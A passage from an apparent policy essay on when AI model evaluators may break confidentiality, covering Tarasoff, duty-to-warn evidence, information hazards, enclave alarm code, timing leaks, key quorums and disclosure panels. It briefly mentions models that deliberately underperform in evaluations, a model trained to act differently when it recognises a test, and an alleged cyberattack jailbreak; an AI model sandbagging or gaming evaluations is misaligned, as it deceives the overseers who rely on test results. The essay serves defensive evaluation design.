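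The philosopher Sissela Bok, in *Secrets* (1983), gives four grounds for professional confidentiality: people's control over information about themselves, respect for their relationships, the pledge of silence, and the benefit to society when people can safely seek help. She considers none of them absolute. The first two concern persons and apply poorly to a company's model, so an AI developer can appeal mainly to the pledge and to the social benefit of testing. Its claim to silence is therefore weaker than a patient's.

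### The Tarasoff case

The California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) is the leading precedent on the limits of confidentiality. Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a University of California, Berkeley hospital. According to the complaint, he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff.

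Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and stopped the attempt to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her on 27 October.

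Her parents sued, and the court held that they could proceed against the therapists. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. Reasonable care may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

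The majority did not want therapists to report every threat. It allowed them to disclose a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and required them to do so discreetly, preserving as much of the patient's privacy as they could. By that standard, the evaluator might tell the electricity company to guard certain sites without saying that an AI model had picked them out or whose model it was.

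Herbert and Young (2002) observe in *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* that the therapists had done everything except warn the victim. The therapists had urged Poddar to continue therapy, told the police and tried to commit him.

Tarasoff nevertheless supports the evaluator less than it first appears to, because Poddar had announced an intention to kill a particular person, while the substation model has only shown that it could help with an attack. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result, would have limited the duty to therapists who actually predict violence. He wrote that holding them liable for failing to predict it would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". An evaluator who has found that a model could help an unknown person attack an unknown town has not predicted violence.

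The California Supreme Court could also point to existing written exceptions to confidentiality. The American Medical Association's 1957 ethical principles let a physician reveal a confidence when this was necessary to protect an individual or the community, and California's evidence code had an exception for dangerous patients. The court could therefore deny that a warning was a breach of trust. An evaluator whose policy has no exception cannot make that argument, so Tarasoff is a better argument for writing an emergency clause than for acting without one.

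Justice Clark dissented, arguing that the new duty would increase violence. He thought people who feared exposure would avoid treatment, and those who came would hide their violent thoughts. A warning would also destroy the trust that therapy depends on. Since many patients make threats and few carry them out, Clark expected the damage to treatment to outweigh the attacks that warnings prevented. His argument resembles the one about owners who refuse outside tests, but researchers can check his against decades of homicide figures.

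### How duty-to-warn laws affected homicide

After Tarasoff most American states adopted rules of their own, at different times. Some require therapists to warn, and others only permit it. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used these differences to estimate the effect on homicide. An earlier version of the study, in the economist's doctoral dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), gives the method in detail. Its basic equation is:

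ln(hᵢₜ) = αmᵢₜ + βdᵢₜ + controls + state effect + year effect + error

Here hᵢₜ is the number of homicides per 100,000 people in state i and year t. The variable m is 1 if the state requires warnings and 0 if it does not, and d is 1 if the state merely permits them and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes national rises and falls. Edwards also allowed each state its own trend and controlled for factors including unemployment, police spending, cocaine arrests and the suicide rate. The coefficient α estimates how much a state's homicide rate changed when it began to require warnings, compared with what would otherwise be expected.

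Using data from 1981 to 2003, Edwards found that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicide by about 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people. Laws that only permit warnings had no statistically significant effect. When the dissertation excluded killings by strangers, the estimated effect of mandatory laws grew by around seven percentage points. This fits the theory, because the duty usually applies only when the therapist can identify the victim. As a check, Edwards tested whether the same laws appeared to affect car theft, larceny and robbery. Three of 30 estimates were significant at the 10% level, the number expected by chance.

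This is the best direct evidence for Clark's prediction, but there are several reasons to doubt the size of the effect:

- California adopted its rule in 1976, before the data begin, so the estimate does not include the effect of Tarasoff in the state where it happened.
- Edwards cites a British finding that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If that share held in America and the whole effect came from this group, its homicides would have to rise by about half. People whom the laws kept out of treatment would enlarge the group, but this is still a very large effect for a law about warnings.
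- Classifying the laws is difficult. Johnson and colleagues note that Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, while Herbert and Young had counted 27. The two surveys differ in date, but also in how they treat courts that had only hinted at a duty.
- Econometricians have since shown that this kind of comparison can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years.

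The study did not test how the laws would have caused the killings. Edwards suggests that patients hid violent thoughts or avoided therapy, or that therapists avoided risky patients. In one survey that Edwards cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information, but therapists had an interest in saying so. Johnson and colleagues describe another survey, in which 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's law. That makes it harder to see how small legal differences could have changed what patients said. It also suggests that AI developers may respond more to what they have heard about an emergency clause than to its wording.

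Edwards concludes that states should repeal mandatory duties to warn or replace them with permission to warn. But the estimate for permissive laws was too imprecise to rule out a harmful effect, so the study offers only limited support for preferring permission. For AI evaluation, the study is mainly a reason to be cautious about requiring evaluators to warn. It provides little evidence about a rare breach of confidentiality that no rule requires.

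### False alarms and motivated evaluators

Even a good evaluator will produce many false alarms if real dangers are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and evaluators flag 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. They will issue 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so only 27% of warnings will be correct.

The California majority called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for saving lives, partly because a warning does much less to a patient than confinement. California required proof beyond reasonable doubt before it confined someone as a mentally disordered sex offender, but a therapist could warn a victim on much weaker evidence. Evaluators could likewise accept a 27% chance that a warning is right if the company they warn would only waste some money on wages by guarding a few substations unnecessarily. They should want better evidence before they warn a government,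 which may respond much more drastically. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

Low thresholds create a different problem for the people who receive the warnings, who can end up with more names than they can watch. A 2013 New York law, for example, requires mental health providers to report patients "likely" to cause harm. According to MDedge, a medical news outlet, the law put about 75,000 people in a database.

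The evaluator's motives matter too. Rivals have a reason to exaggerate a danger, and so does a nonprofit that wants publicity or more funding. An evaluator that wants the owner's next contract might play the danger down. Owners are also biased toward understating it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers who grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models have an incentive to understate it.

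Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra adds that the science of whether humans might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods of measurement. In an emergency, however, publishing the evidence would often spread the danger, so the public has to trust the warning when it is hardest to check, particularly if the danger is loss of control and experts disagree about what the transcripts show.

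### Lost access and information hazards

Evaluators who break the promise may also lose future access, for the same reasons that favour fixed rules. Research on Tarasoff warnings gives some reason to think the damage need not be total. Johnson and colleagues cite a study in which therapists who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand reported a positive effect or no effect on the relationship. Warnings given without that discussion damaged the relationship. An evaluator could likewise tell the owner before contacting anyone else, unless the owner might use the time to hide the evidence or launch the model.

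Evaluators can also lose access by staying silent. If an attack blacked out a city and people later learned that evaluators had read the plan beforehand, the public would have little reason to trust confidential testing. A legislature might then impose secrecy rules much looser than any owner wanted.

Warning people about a danger can also spread it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Detailed data, such as the list of substations, is an obvious example. But a general idea can be enough for a capable reader to cause harm, and showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can encourage others to attempt it. Bostrom adds that drawing attention even to a known idea can be dangerous, because an attacker has many options and a warning shows which ones the experts fear.

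Even a warning as brief as "a new model can plan a blackout from public maps" may be too much to publish. Attackers would learn what to ask for, and rival developers would learn that the ability is achievable. Trying to suppress the news is also risky because, as Bostrom points out, clumsy secrecy may convince an adversary that an idea is valuable.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance of an attack if nobody gives a warning, and r the proportion by which a warning reduces that chance. Let q be the chance that the warning leaks and causes an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If an attack does harm H and the warning has other costs C, such as lost access, then warning is worthwhile only if:

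(pr − q)H > C.

Suppose p is 1% and a warning would prevent 30% of attacks, so that pr is 0.3%. If q is 0.1%, the warning lowers the chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points, which is a large benefit if an attack would kill thousands of people. If q is 0.4%, the warning makes an attack more likely. A larger H then makes the warning worse, so the enormous harm that people often cite to justify disclosure is a reason against it in this case.

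The values of r and q depend heavily on who is told. A public post makes q highest and may add little protection, while calling the electricity company and naming only the sites gives attackers almost nothing. Information hazards are therefore a strong objection to publishing but a weak one to telling the few people who can act.

### Four positions and three cases

People who accept all these considerations can still disagree about how firmly the promise binds. Some would say an evaluator must never break it. Others think it gives way once the harm is great enough, and still others think it does so only where the text contains an exception. A more complicated view is that the protocol should forbid every breach, but that a person may sometimes be right to commit one openly and accept the penalty.

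Three cases bring out the differences. In each, the release policy permits only the four ratings.

- **Friday's attack.** An embedded evaluator is reading records of how the owner's staff have used a secret model. In one conversation, a contractor asks how to disable a particular substation on Friday and mentions having bought the tools.
- **The unlaunched model.** The evaluator has found the substation plans in the original test. The owner intends to launch the model in six months, and nobody is known to be planning an attack.
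- **The submarines.** An evaluator from one state tests a rival state's model and finds that it can locate the submarines of the evaluator's own navy from public data. The navy could change its routes if it knew.

| Position | Friday's attack | The unlaunched model | The submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| Threshold of harm | Warn at once | Press the owner first | Disputed |
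| Written exceptions only | Silence, unless a clause applies | Silence, unless a clause applies | Silence, unless a clause applies |
| Open breach with a penalty | Warn, then admit it | Press the owner first | Silence, but hard to enforce |

An absolute rule against breaking the promise is attractive because nobody can stretch it. Immanuel Kant defended a similar rule against lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains his argument that if everyone lied to escape harm, people would stop believing such statements and the lies would no longer work. Similarly, owners might stop trusting evaluators' promises if evaluators broke them whenever the stakes seemed high. But this argument counts against broad exceptions more than narrow ones. Owners could still trust evaluators who break confidentiality only to stop a specific, imminent attack, since few owners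 expect to need silence about one.

An owner may also not believe a promise of absolute silence. Bostrom uses the term "commitment hazard" for information that weakens someone's ability to commit credibly. A transcript can weaken an evaluator's promise of silence in this way, so an owner who wants absolute silence should ask for a sealed run.

A threshold gives the intuitively right answer about Friday and is close to Ross's view, but it would have to require that the harm be likely and near as well as large. If the threshold were simply 100 expected deaths, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing ten million people would exceed it, since that amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. An evaluator could then claim an emergency for almost any model with a remote chance of causing a catastrophe. With the stricter wording, the unlaunched model would fall below the threshold until the owner prepared to launch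 it without a fix. Somebody would still have to make the estimate, and Ross thought that judgements about particular acts were never certain and always involved "a moral risk". His view therefore gives an owner no way to work out its worst case.

Allowing only written exceptions gives the owner that certainty. California moved in this direction after Tarasoff. *Back to the Past in California* (Weinstock, Vari, Leong and colleagues, 2006) describes a statute that limited therapists' liability and made clear that victims had to be readily identifiable. This approach works well for anything the drafters foresaw, and a general clause about imminent deaths would cover Friday's attack. But if they forgot to write one, the evaluator must keep quiet while the contractor drives to the substation. The people who depend on that substation took no part in the drafting and never agreed to bear the consequences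 of an omission, which weakens the defense that the parties should have drafted a better policy.

Open breach deals with this remaining case. The evaluator calls the police, tells the owner what it has done, and accepts the consequences set out in the contract, such as damages or a ban from future tests. Martin Luther King Jr. defended breaking unjust laws on similar terms in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), though here the evaluator may think the rule is a good one. Because evaluators' judgement is fallible, a rule can be right for them in general even when a particular evaluator is right to break it. Ross similarly held in *The Right and the Good*, which contains the 1930 essay, that a person who rightly breaks a promise still has a duty to make it up to the person they made it to.

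The penalty also makes the warning more believable, since few people would accept a heavy penalty to spread a rumour. As an example of such a penalty, Soulier, Maislen and Beck (2010), in *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, mention a psychiatrist who gave a Tarasoff warning and was found liable in court for breach of confidentiality. Openness helps too. Bok, writing about whistleblowers, observed that an open accusation is fairer to the accused and lets others inspect the accuser's motives.

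Setting the penalty is difficult. If it is small, a wealthy rival will pay it to damage a competitor. If it is ruinous, it will deter a careful evaluator who is 80% sure but may not deter a fanatic who is completely sure. It also seems unfair to ruin someone for a warning that saved a town. The parties could reduce the penalty if the warning proves correct, but then evaluators will expect leniency and the prohibition will begin to work like a threshold. This position is most useful for rare emergencies that a reasonable drafter missed, and written exceptions should cover the common ones.

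The submarine case is difficult for every position except the absolute rule. The evaluator's government could sincerely argue that vulnerable submarines weaken nuclear deterrence and make war more likely, which would put the finding above any threshold. The rival government could reply that the inspector it admitted had acted as a spy. Drafters can exclude findings whose main effect is to give one side a military advantage, but both governments would then argue about what the main effect was. A penalty for open breach would probably fail as well, because the evaluator's own state would protect its inspector and might even promote them. The rival could punish that state only by ending inspections, and would then lose its own view of the other side's models.

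## Building an alarm into the permitted output

In a sealed run nobody is present to apply an emergency clause, so the parties have to write it into the release code. The alarm then becomes one more permitted output. For the substation example, the last lines of the code might be:

```
ratings := rate(answers)
alarm := checkA(answers) and checkB(answers)
wait until 18:00
release(ratings, alarm)
```

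checkA and checkB are two examiners inside the enclave, each looking for grave dangers outside the four rated hazards. Both parties sign the code. If both examiners flag the substation plans, the report contains four "low" ratings and an alarm. The alarm is not a breach, because the owner accepted it as a possible result before uploading the weights.

### How much each design reveals

The simplest design is an alarm code that is either on or off. It doubles the 81 possible results to 162, so the most that one report can carry rises by exactly one bit, from log₂ 81 to log₂ 162. An alarm that sounds in one run in fifty reveals only about 0.14 bits on average, but the owner should plan for the full bit in case someone rigs the alarm to reveal a secret. If the alarm replaces the ratings, there are 82 possible results and the maximum rises by less than 0.02 bits. However, the recipient then loses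 the ratings whenever the alarm sounds, which seems worse than allowing the extra bit.

A bare alarm lets the owner delay the launch and search for the problem, but an electricity company could do little with it. The code could also name a hazard class, such as physical infrastructure, loss of human control, large-scale fraud or "other". Together with "no alarm", these classes give the alarm five possible values, which raises the number of possible results to 405 and releases up to 2.3 extra bits. An official who sees "physical infrastructure" at least knows which agency to call. The "other" class is needed in case a danger fits none of the named classes.

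Neither kind of alarm gives the recipient anything to check, so the enclave can also send out an encrypted copy of the answers that set off the alarm. Nobody can read the copy until a quorum (an agreed minimum number of key holders) decides to open it. Schnabl and colleagues require their enclaves to keep nothing between sessions, so that no leftover text or hidden channel survives, and this sealed evidence is a deliberate exception.

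The usual way to divide the key is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose there are five holders and any three may open the evidence. The enclave picks a random curve y = s + ax + bx², where s is the key and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime number. It sends each holder a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s, but two points are consistent with every possible value of s, so two holders who collude learn nothing about the key.

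If each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more are corrupt is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single trusted person. If each has a 10% chance of being unreachable on a given weekend, the chance that too few are available is about 0.9%. Both figures assume that the holders fail independently, which is doubtful if three of them work for the same government. The owner's worst-case leak is also much larger than one bit, because an opened transcript can contain thousands of bits. The plan can reduce the leak by sealing only the flagged answers, up to a fixed length.

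The parties can go further and approve a follow-up test when they sign the original one, to run only if the alarm sounds. For example, two named engineers might question the model for two days and read whatever it writes. They would see hundreds of answers instead of one sealed extract, so this design can reveal the most. Its main advantage is speed, since the parties have already done the slow work of agreeing. But they don't know what the danger will be when they sign, so they have to approve a kind of inquiry instead of a list of questions. They also need the owner to leave the encrypted weights in place, because an owner who could switch off the enclave after an alarm could easily avoid the follow-up.

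### Constant length and timing

People outside an enclave can see when a message leaves it and how long the message is. Suppose the second examiner takes ten minutes and runs only when the first has flagged something. A run that lasts ten minutes longer than usual then reveals that the first examiner found a possible danger, even if the second dismissed it. Whoever pays for the enclave could infer this from the bill.

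The same problem affects differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) points out that an analyst sees how long a query takes as well as its answer. In *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan consider a query that adds zero to a total for each person in a database, but pauses for a second whenever it reaches someone with an embarrassing record. The length of the delay shows how many such people there are, even though the total reveals nothing about them.

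*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) places timing attacks among those that need the most capable and determined adversaries. That is reasonable for faint signals from a processor, but a person needs only a clock to notice a ten-minute delay.

The remedy is for the enclave to do the same work every time. It runs both examiners whatever the first one finds, then waits until a fixed hour to release the report. It attaches a sealed package of the same size to every report, because encryption usually doesn't hide a message's length. When there is no alarm, the package contains random data. The drawback of this approach is that every run takes as long as the slowest one. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes a sandbox built on related principles, with fixed processing times, for running untrusted code on secret data.

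The parties also have to decide what the code should report if the deadline arrives before the examiners finish. If it reports "no alarm", an owner can hide a danger by making the model slow. If it reports an alarm, ordinary software faults will cause false alarms. A third value, "check incomplete", avoids both problems and adds about 0.6 bits to the output.

### False alarms and the second examiner

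Because alarming models are rare, most of an automated examiner's alarms will be false, as a human evaluator's would be. If 20 of 1,000 models are alarming, and the examiner flags 95% of those and 5% of the harmless ones, it will raise 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about 28% of its alarms will be correct.

Now suppose the code raises an alarm only if two independent examiners agree. The second examiner confirms 95% of the 19 correct flags, leaving about 18, and only 5% of the 49 false ones, leaving two or three. About 88% of alarms are then correct, but the share of alarming models that the system catches falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

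| Rule, for 1,000 models | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct | Alarming models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 19 | 49 | 28% | 1 |
| Two independent examiners must agree | 18 | 2.5 | 88% | 2 |
| Either of two independent examiners is enough | 20 | 96 | 17% | 0 |
| Two must agree, but half the false flags have a shared cause | 18 | 26 | 41% | 2 |

When the evidence is sealed, false alarms also threaten privacy. If the quorum opened the evidence after every alarm, it would expose the secrets of 49 harmless models with one examiner, or two or three with two independent examiners.

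The improvement depends on the examiners making different mistakes. Two language models with similar training may both mistake a substation maintenance manual for an attack plan. If a tenth of the first examiner's false flags come from confusions that the second always repeats, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 88% to 72%. If half do, it falls to 41%. If the second examiner is a copy of the first, it confirms all 49 false alarms and the share is 28%, the same as with one examiner. A danger that both examiners overlook will also get through, even if either one could raise the alarm alone.

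Using models from different developers would help, though many of them were trained on much the same internet text. Combining different methods would probably help more, with one examiner reading the answers and the other inspecting the model's internal activity. The plan can also list several possible examiners and have the enclave choose among them at random, so that an owner who wants to hide a danger would have to fool all of them.

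A 2% share of alarming models may be too high, since dangers outside the listed hazards are presumably rarer than dangers in general. At 0.2%, only about 4% of a single examiner's alarms are correct, compared with 42% when two examiners must agree. Requiring a third independent examiner to agree would raise this to 93%, but the system would then miss about one alarming model in seven.

### Triggering the alarm to extract a secret

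A party that can set off the alarm at will can use it to extract secrets. The evaluator could use it, like any other permitted bit, to learn about the owner's training method. The owner could try to expose the evaluator's questions by training a model to write something shocking when it recognises a test, so that the quorum opens the evidence.

Computer scientists call the deliberate release of secret information declassification. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, gave a name to the property that the parties need here. A program has it if an attacker can influence neither what the program releases nor whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a program of this form:

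```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

If x is true, the program copies the secret z to y, where the public can read it. The release is robust if the attacker can change neither x nor z. An attacker who controls x can decide whether the release happens, and one who can overwrite z with another secret can decide what is released. In the alarm code, x is the examiners' verdict and z is the sealed evidence.

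Their formal definition compares two possible sets of secrets, M₁ and M₂. For example, the owner might use the training method in M₁ but not in M₂. Let c be the trusted code, with gaps where the attacker can insert instructions, and let a and a′ be any two ways of filling those gaps. Leaving aside programs that never finish, the code is robust if

c[a] looks the same on M₁ and M₂ ⟹ c[a′] looks the same on M₁ and M₂.

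An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches. Myers and colleagues show how to check this before the program runs. The programmer labels each piece of data as secret or public and as trusted or untrusted. The checker then allows a release only if the data and every condition leading to the release are trusted.

An AI evaluation cannot quite meet this standard, because the evaluator's questions are supposed to influence the answers and so affect whether the alarm sounds. Myers and colleagues offer a weaker property, qualified robustness, for such cases. The programmer marks certain points where the program may start treating untrusted data as trusted, usually after a check. In an enclave, the input filter could be one of these points, treating questions within the agreed scope as trusted.

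The weaker property, qualified robustness, gives the owner less protection than its name suggests. Sabelfeld and Sands observe in *Declassification* that it deliberately disregards the values of data the program has accepted in this way. A rigged question that gets past the filter therefore does not count as a violation. They also find that it fails one of their tests for a sound definition, that a permitted release must not mask another leak. The definitions of Myers and colleagues also ignore timing, so a program could satisfy them and still reveal the verdict through a delay.

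Sabelfeld and Sands sort release rules by what a program releases (including how much), who controls the release, where in the code it happens and when. They give the example of a policy that covers too little because it only limits each purchase to releasing at most four digits of a credit card number. An attacker who can choose the digits can ask for different ones each time and have all sixteen after four purchases. An alarm limited to one bit per run has the same weakness if the evaluator can keep changing the questions. Tlaie and Farrell likewise warn about outsiders who repeatedly query an evaluation system to learn how a model works, and recommend restricting the kinds of query it accepts.

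An alarm clause therefore needs a rule of each kind:

| Dimension | Possible rule for the alarm |
|---|---|
| What | One bit, plus sealed evidence of a fixed length that leaves out the evaluator's questions |
| Who | Only the signed examiners can set it off, and each party has inspected both |
| Where | Only the final output gate can release it |
| When | At a fixed hour after both checks, and in no more than three runs for each model version |

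### Overrides that leave a record

In a supervised run, the evaluator's staff may notice something that the examiners missed, so the parties may want to let people raise the alarm themselves. Hospitals have long used a similar arrangement, called break-the-glass access, for medical records. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual form, in which a clinician can override the normal limits in an emergency but must give a reason, and the system logs the access for later review. *Controlled BTG* applies the idea to medical devices as well as records.

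The best figures come from the São João hospital in Porto. Portuguese law allows only certain specialists to see genetic reports. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning and had to choose or write a reason before going on. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, counted 5,608 such attempts by the end of 2012. The user gave up after the warning in 2,537 of them (45%) and went ahead in the other 3,071.

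The warning seems to have deterred many people, but overrides still outnumbered ordinary accesses by more than five to one. The authorised specialists opened genetic reports only 567 times in the same period. One user made 137 overrides and cited urgency for 134 of them. Many other users had good reasons, such as being the doctor who had ordered the test, which suggests that the list of authorised people was too short. Porto was not unusual. A Norwegian study cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* found that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

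Nobody can investigate thousands of overrides properly, especially if most of the reasons come from a menu. An evaluator's override would have to be rare enough for someone to read every entry. If evaluators kept using the override for the same kind of danger, the parties should add that danger to the ordinary schema. A record also protects an AI developer less than it protects a patient, because a rival that has seen a trade secret can use it whatever happens at the review.

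The hospital software writes the log, and a dishonest administrator could presumably switch it off. Cryptography can tie the record more closely to the access it records. In *Making Decryption Accountable*, Ryan (2017) introduces the idea with a story from his teens. When he went out, he would leave a sealed envelope at home saying where he was. His parents could open it if he didn't come back, but if he returned on time, he could see that they hadn't opened it.

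Ryan's digital version puts the decryption key in a hardware device that never gives it out. To open a sealed file, the key's users go through four steps:

1. They enter a request in a log that allows additions but no deletions.
2. They obtain a proof that the request is in the log, and another that the log still contains every earlier entry.
3. The device checks both proofs against its stored fingerprint of the log.
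4. If the proofs are valid, the device decrypts the file and stores the log's new fingerprint.

Someone might try to cheat by keeping two logs, one for the device and another to show the owner. Ryan's device therefore also signs its current fingerprint together with a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing figure from a stock exchange. The owner can check that the signature is recent and that the fingerprint matches the log it has been reading. An owner who cannot access the log should assume the agreement has broken down.

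The parties can combine this with a quorum. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols* (2023) describes a system in which several automatic trustees each hold a share of the key and do their part of the decryption only after verifying the log. The owner would then know that anyone who had opened the evidence had the required number of shares and left a public trace. But the quorum cannot open the evidence without the owner finding out, which could be a problem if the owner is the source of the danger. Ryan also leaves open who may ask for a decryption and in what circumstances, so the release policy has to settle both.

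### Published protocols and unforeseen dangers

Neither the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues nor the prototype for signed plans includes an emergency clause, though other designs or private contracts may have one. The prototype's appeals process comes closest, but it exists to clear false flags.

In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, the parties choose the test code, so they could easily have it include an alarm in the result. But the enclave publishes the result in a public log so that users can later confirm that the model they are talking to is the one that passed. Attackers could also read the log, so the parties would have to encrypt the alarm before publishing it and give the key to the intended recipients.

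More fundamentally, examiners can flag only what their instructions cover. Suppose, for example, that they have a broad instruction to flag any answer that could help a few people kill many others or cut off an essential service. They would probably flag the substation plans, but they might still miss a plan to quietly rig a national election, because it would neither kill anyone nor interrupt a service.

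Some dangers are also hard to see in any single answer. One answer might locate the substations, another might rank transformers by how long they take to replace, and a third might explain how guards plan their rounds. An examiner reading one answer at a time could pass all three. If no question in the test concerns electricity, the plans may never appear. Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Such a model might give an examiner nothing to flag.

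For these reasons, nobody can measure the 95% detection rate for dangers that nobody has thought of. The parties could get a rough estimate by finalizing the examiners' instructions and then asking a separate team to invent dangers that the instruction writers have never seen. The estimate would probably be too high, because the team would tend to imagine much the same dangers as the writers.

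## Who decides, who is told and how long the owner gets

An alarm in the output can show that something is wrong, but people still have to judge how serious the danger is and act on it. An emergency clause must therefore say who makes that judgement, who is told about the finding, and how much time the owner gets before others are told. Drug trials, company audits and software security offer evidence on these choices. The most instructive recent case is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, which leaked in October 2026, a day before the official fixes came out.

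### Who decides

Letting the evaluator decide alone is quickest, because the evaluator has already read the evidence and the owner cannot block a warning. But the owner has to trust the evaluator's judgement, which gets harder as more people share the secret. Suppose 100 organisations know of a danger and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to speak early. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse, because the outcome depends on whoever is most eager to act.

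*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes a similar case involving PHP. Close to 100 vendors were preparing fixes under an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until a set time. One of them, the security company Chainguard, published repaired versions at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, about six hours before the agreed release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said the disclosure guidelines allowed this once there was evidence of attacks, and that other vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working attack.

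Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that if probing is enough to end an embargo, no embargo can last, because someone is always probing. But Lorenc's reading had some basis, since Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to exploit the flaws dated from 17 October. Two well-informed people therefore disagreed about whether the facts met the emergency exception. Better wording would have helped, but someone would still have had to decide whether it applied.

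Requiring every party to agree prevents surprises of this kind, but it gives the owner a veto. A disclosure that needs the owner's signature is a waiver, which an evaluator can request without any emergency clause. Joint decisions can also fail when everyone means well. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that an outside audit found signs of one of the PHP flaws in 2024. The PHP security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on a fix because each option risked breaking existing software, and work stalled and restarted for months. In fairness, nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server.

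A standing neutral panel falls between these two arrangements, and medicine has long used such panels. In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians sees the unblinded results, compares them with stopping rules written before the trial, and advises the sponsor whether to continue.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, included a trial that compared hormone pills with a placebo in 16,608 women past menopause. The planners expected it to last eight and a half years and set boundaries in advance for the main diseases, along with an index that combined the harms and benefits. By the spring of 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, 166 women on hormones and 124 on placebo had developed invasive breast cancer. When the committee met on 31 May, the test statistic for breast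 cancer was 3.19, past the boundary of 2.32, and the combined index also pointed to harm. The committee advised stopping the trial, and the women learned in July that they should stop taking the pills. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) describes the trial and the decision to stop it.

The committee had taken a milder step in 2000 and 2001, before the results had crossed the boundary for any particular disease. It had the investigators tell participants that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots had increased, and that the trial was continuing because the overall balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. An AI panel could do the same when it finds the evidence worrying but incomplete.

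An AI panel would have a harder job in some respects. The hormone committee was looking for diseases on a list and had a placebo group for comparison, whereas a panel reading the substation plans would have one transcript and no boundary to check it against. The committee also only gave advice, which worked partly because the sponsor was a government health institute rather than the company that made the pills. An AI panel's vote has to be binding, because the owner would regain its veto if the panel could only advise.

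The panel members need to be chosen before the test, since two parties already in a dispute will struggle to agree on anyone. Each side could name one member and let those two choose a third, as often happens in commercial arbitration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independence rules for auditors that would also suit panel members, including disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work. In a sealed run, the panel members can be the key holders who open the encrypted evidence.

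The policy should also say what happens if the panel does not answer in time. If silence counts as "no", an owner can block disclosure by making one member hard to reach. If the panel meets only after an alarm, the meeting itself reveals that there was one. The panel should therefore hold a short call after every test, even when there is nothing to discuss.

### Who is told

The people who might hear about the substation plans need different amounts of detail, and telling each of them carries a different risk.

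| Recipient | What they could do | What they need to know | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Delay the launch, retrain the model, search its logs | The model's answers, but not necessarily the test questions | The owner buries the finding |
| A government | Have the electricity company guard its sites | The kind of target and the urgency | Officials overreact, or keep the method for their own use |
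| A rival developer or state | Test its own model for the same ability | The kind of task to test | The rival learns that the ability is achievable |
| The public | Put pressure on the owner and the government | That a danger exists and someone is dealing with it | Panic and imitation |

American company auditors have a legal procedure for widening the circle in stages. Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, and it applies when an auditor comes across signs of an illegal act:

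1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. If so, it tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
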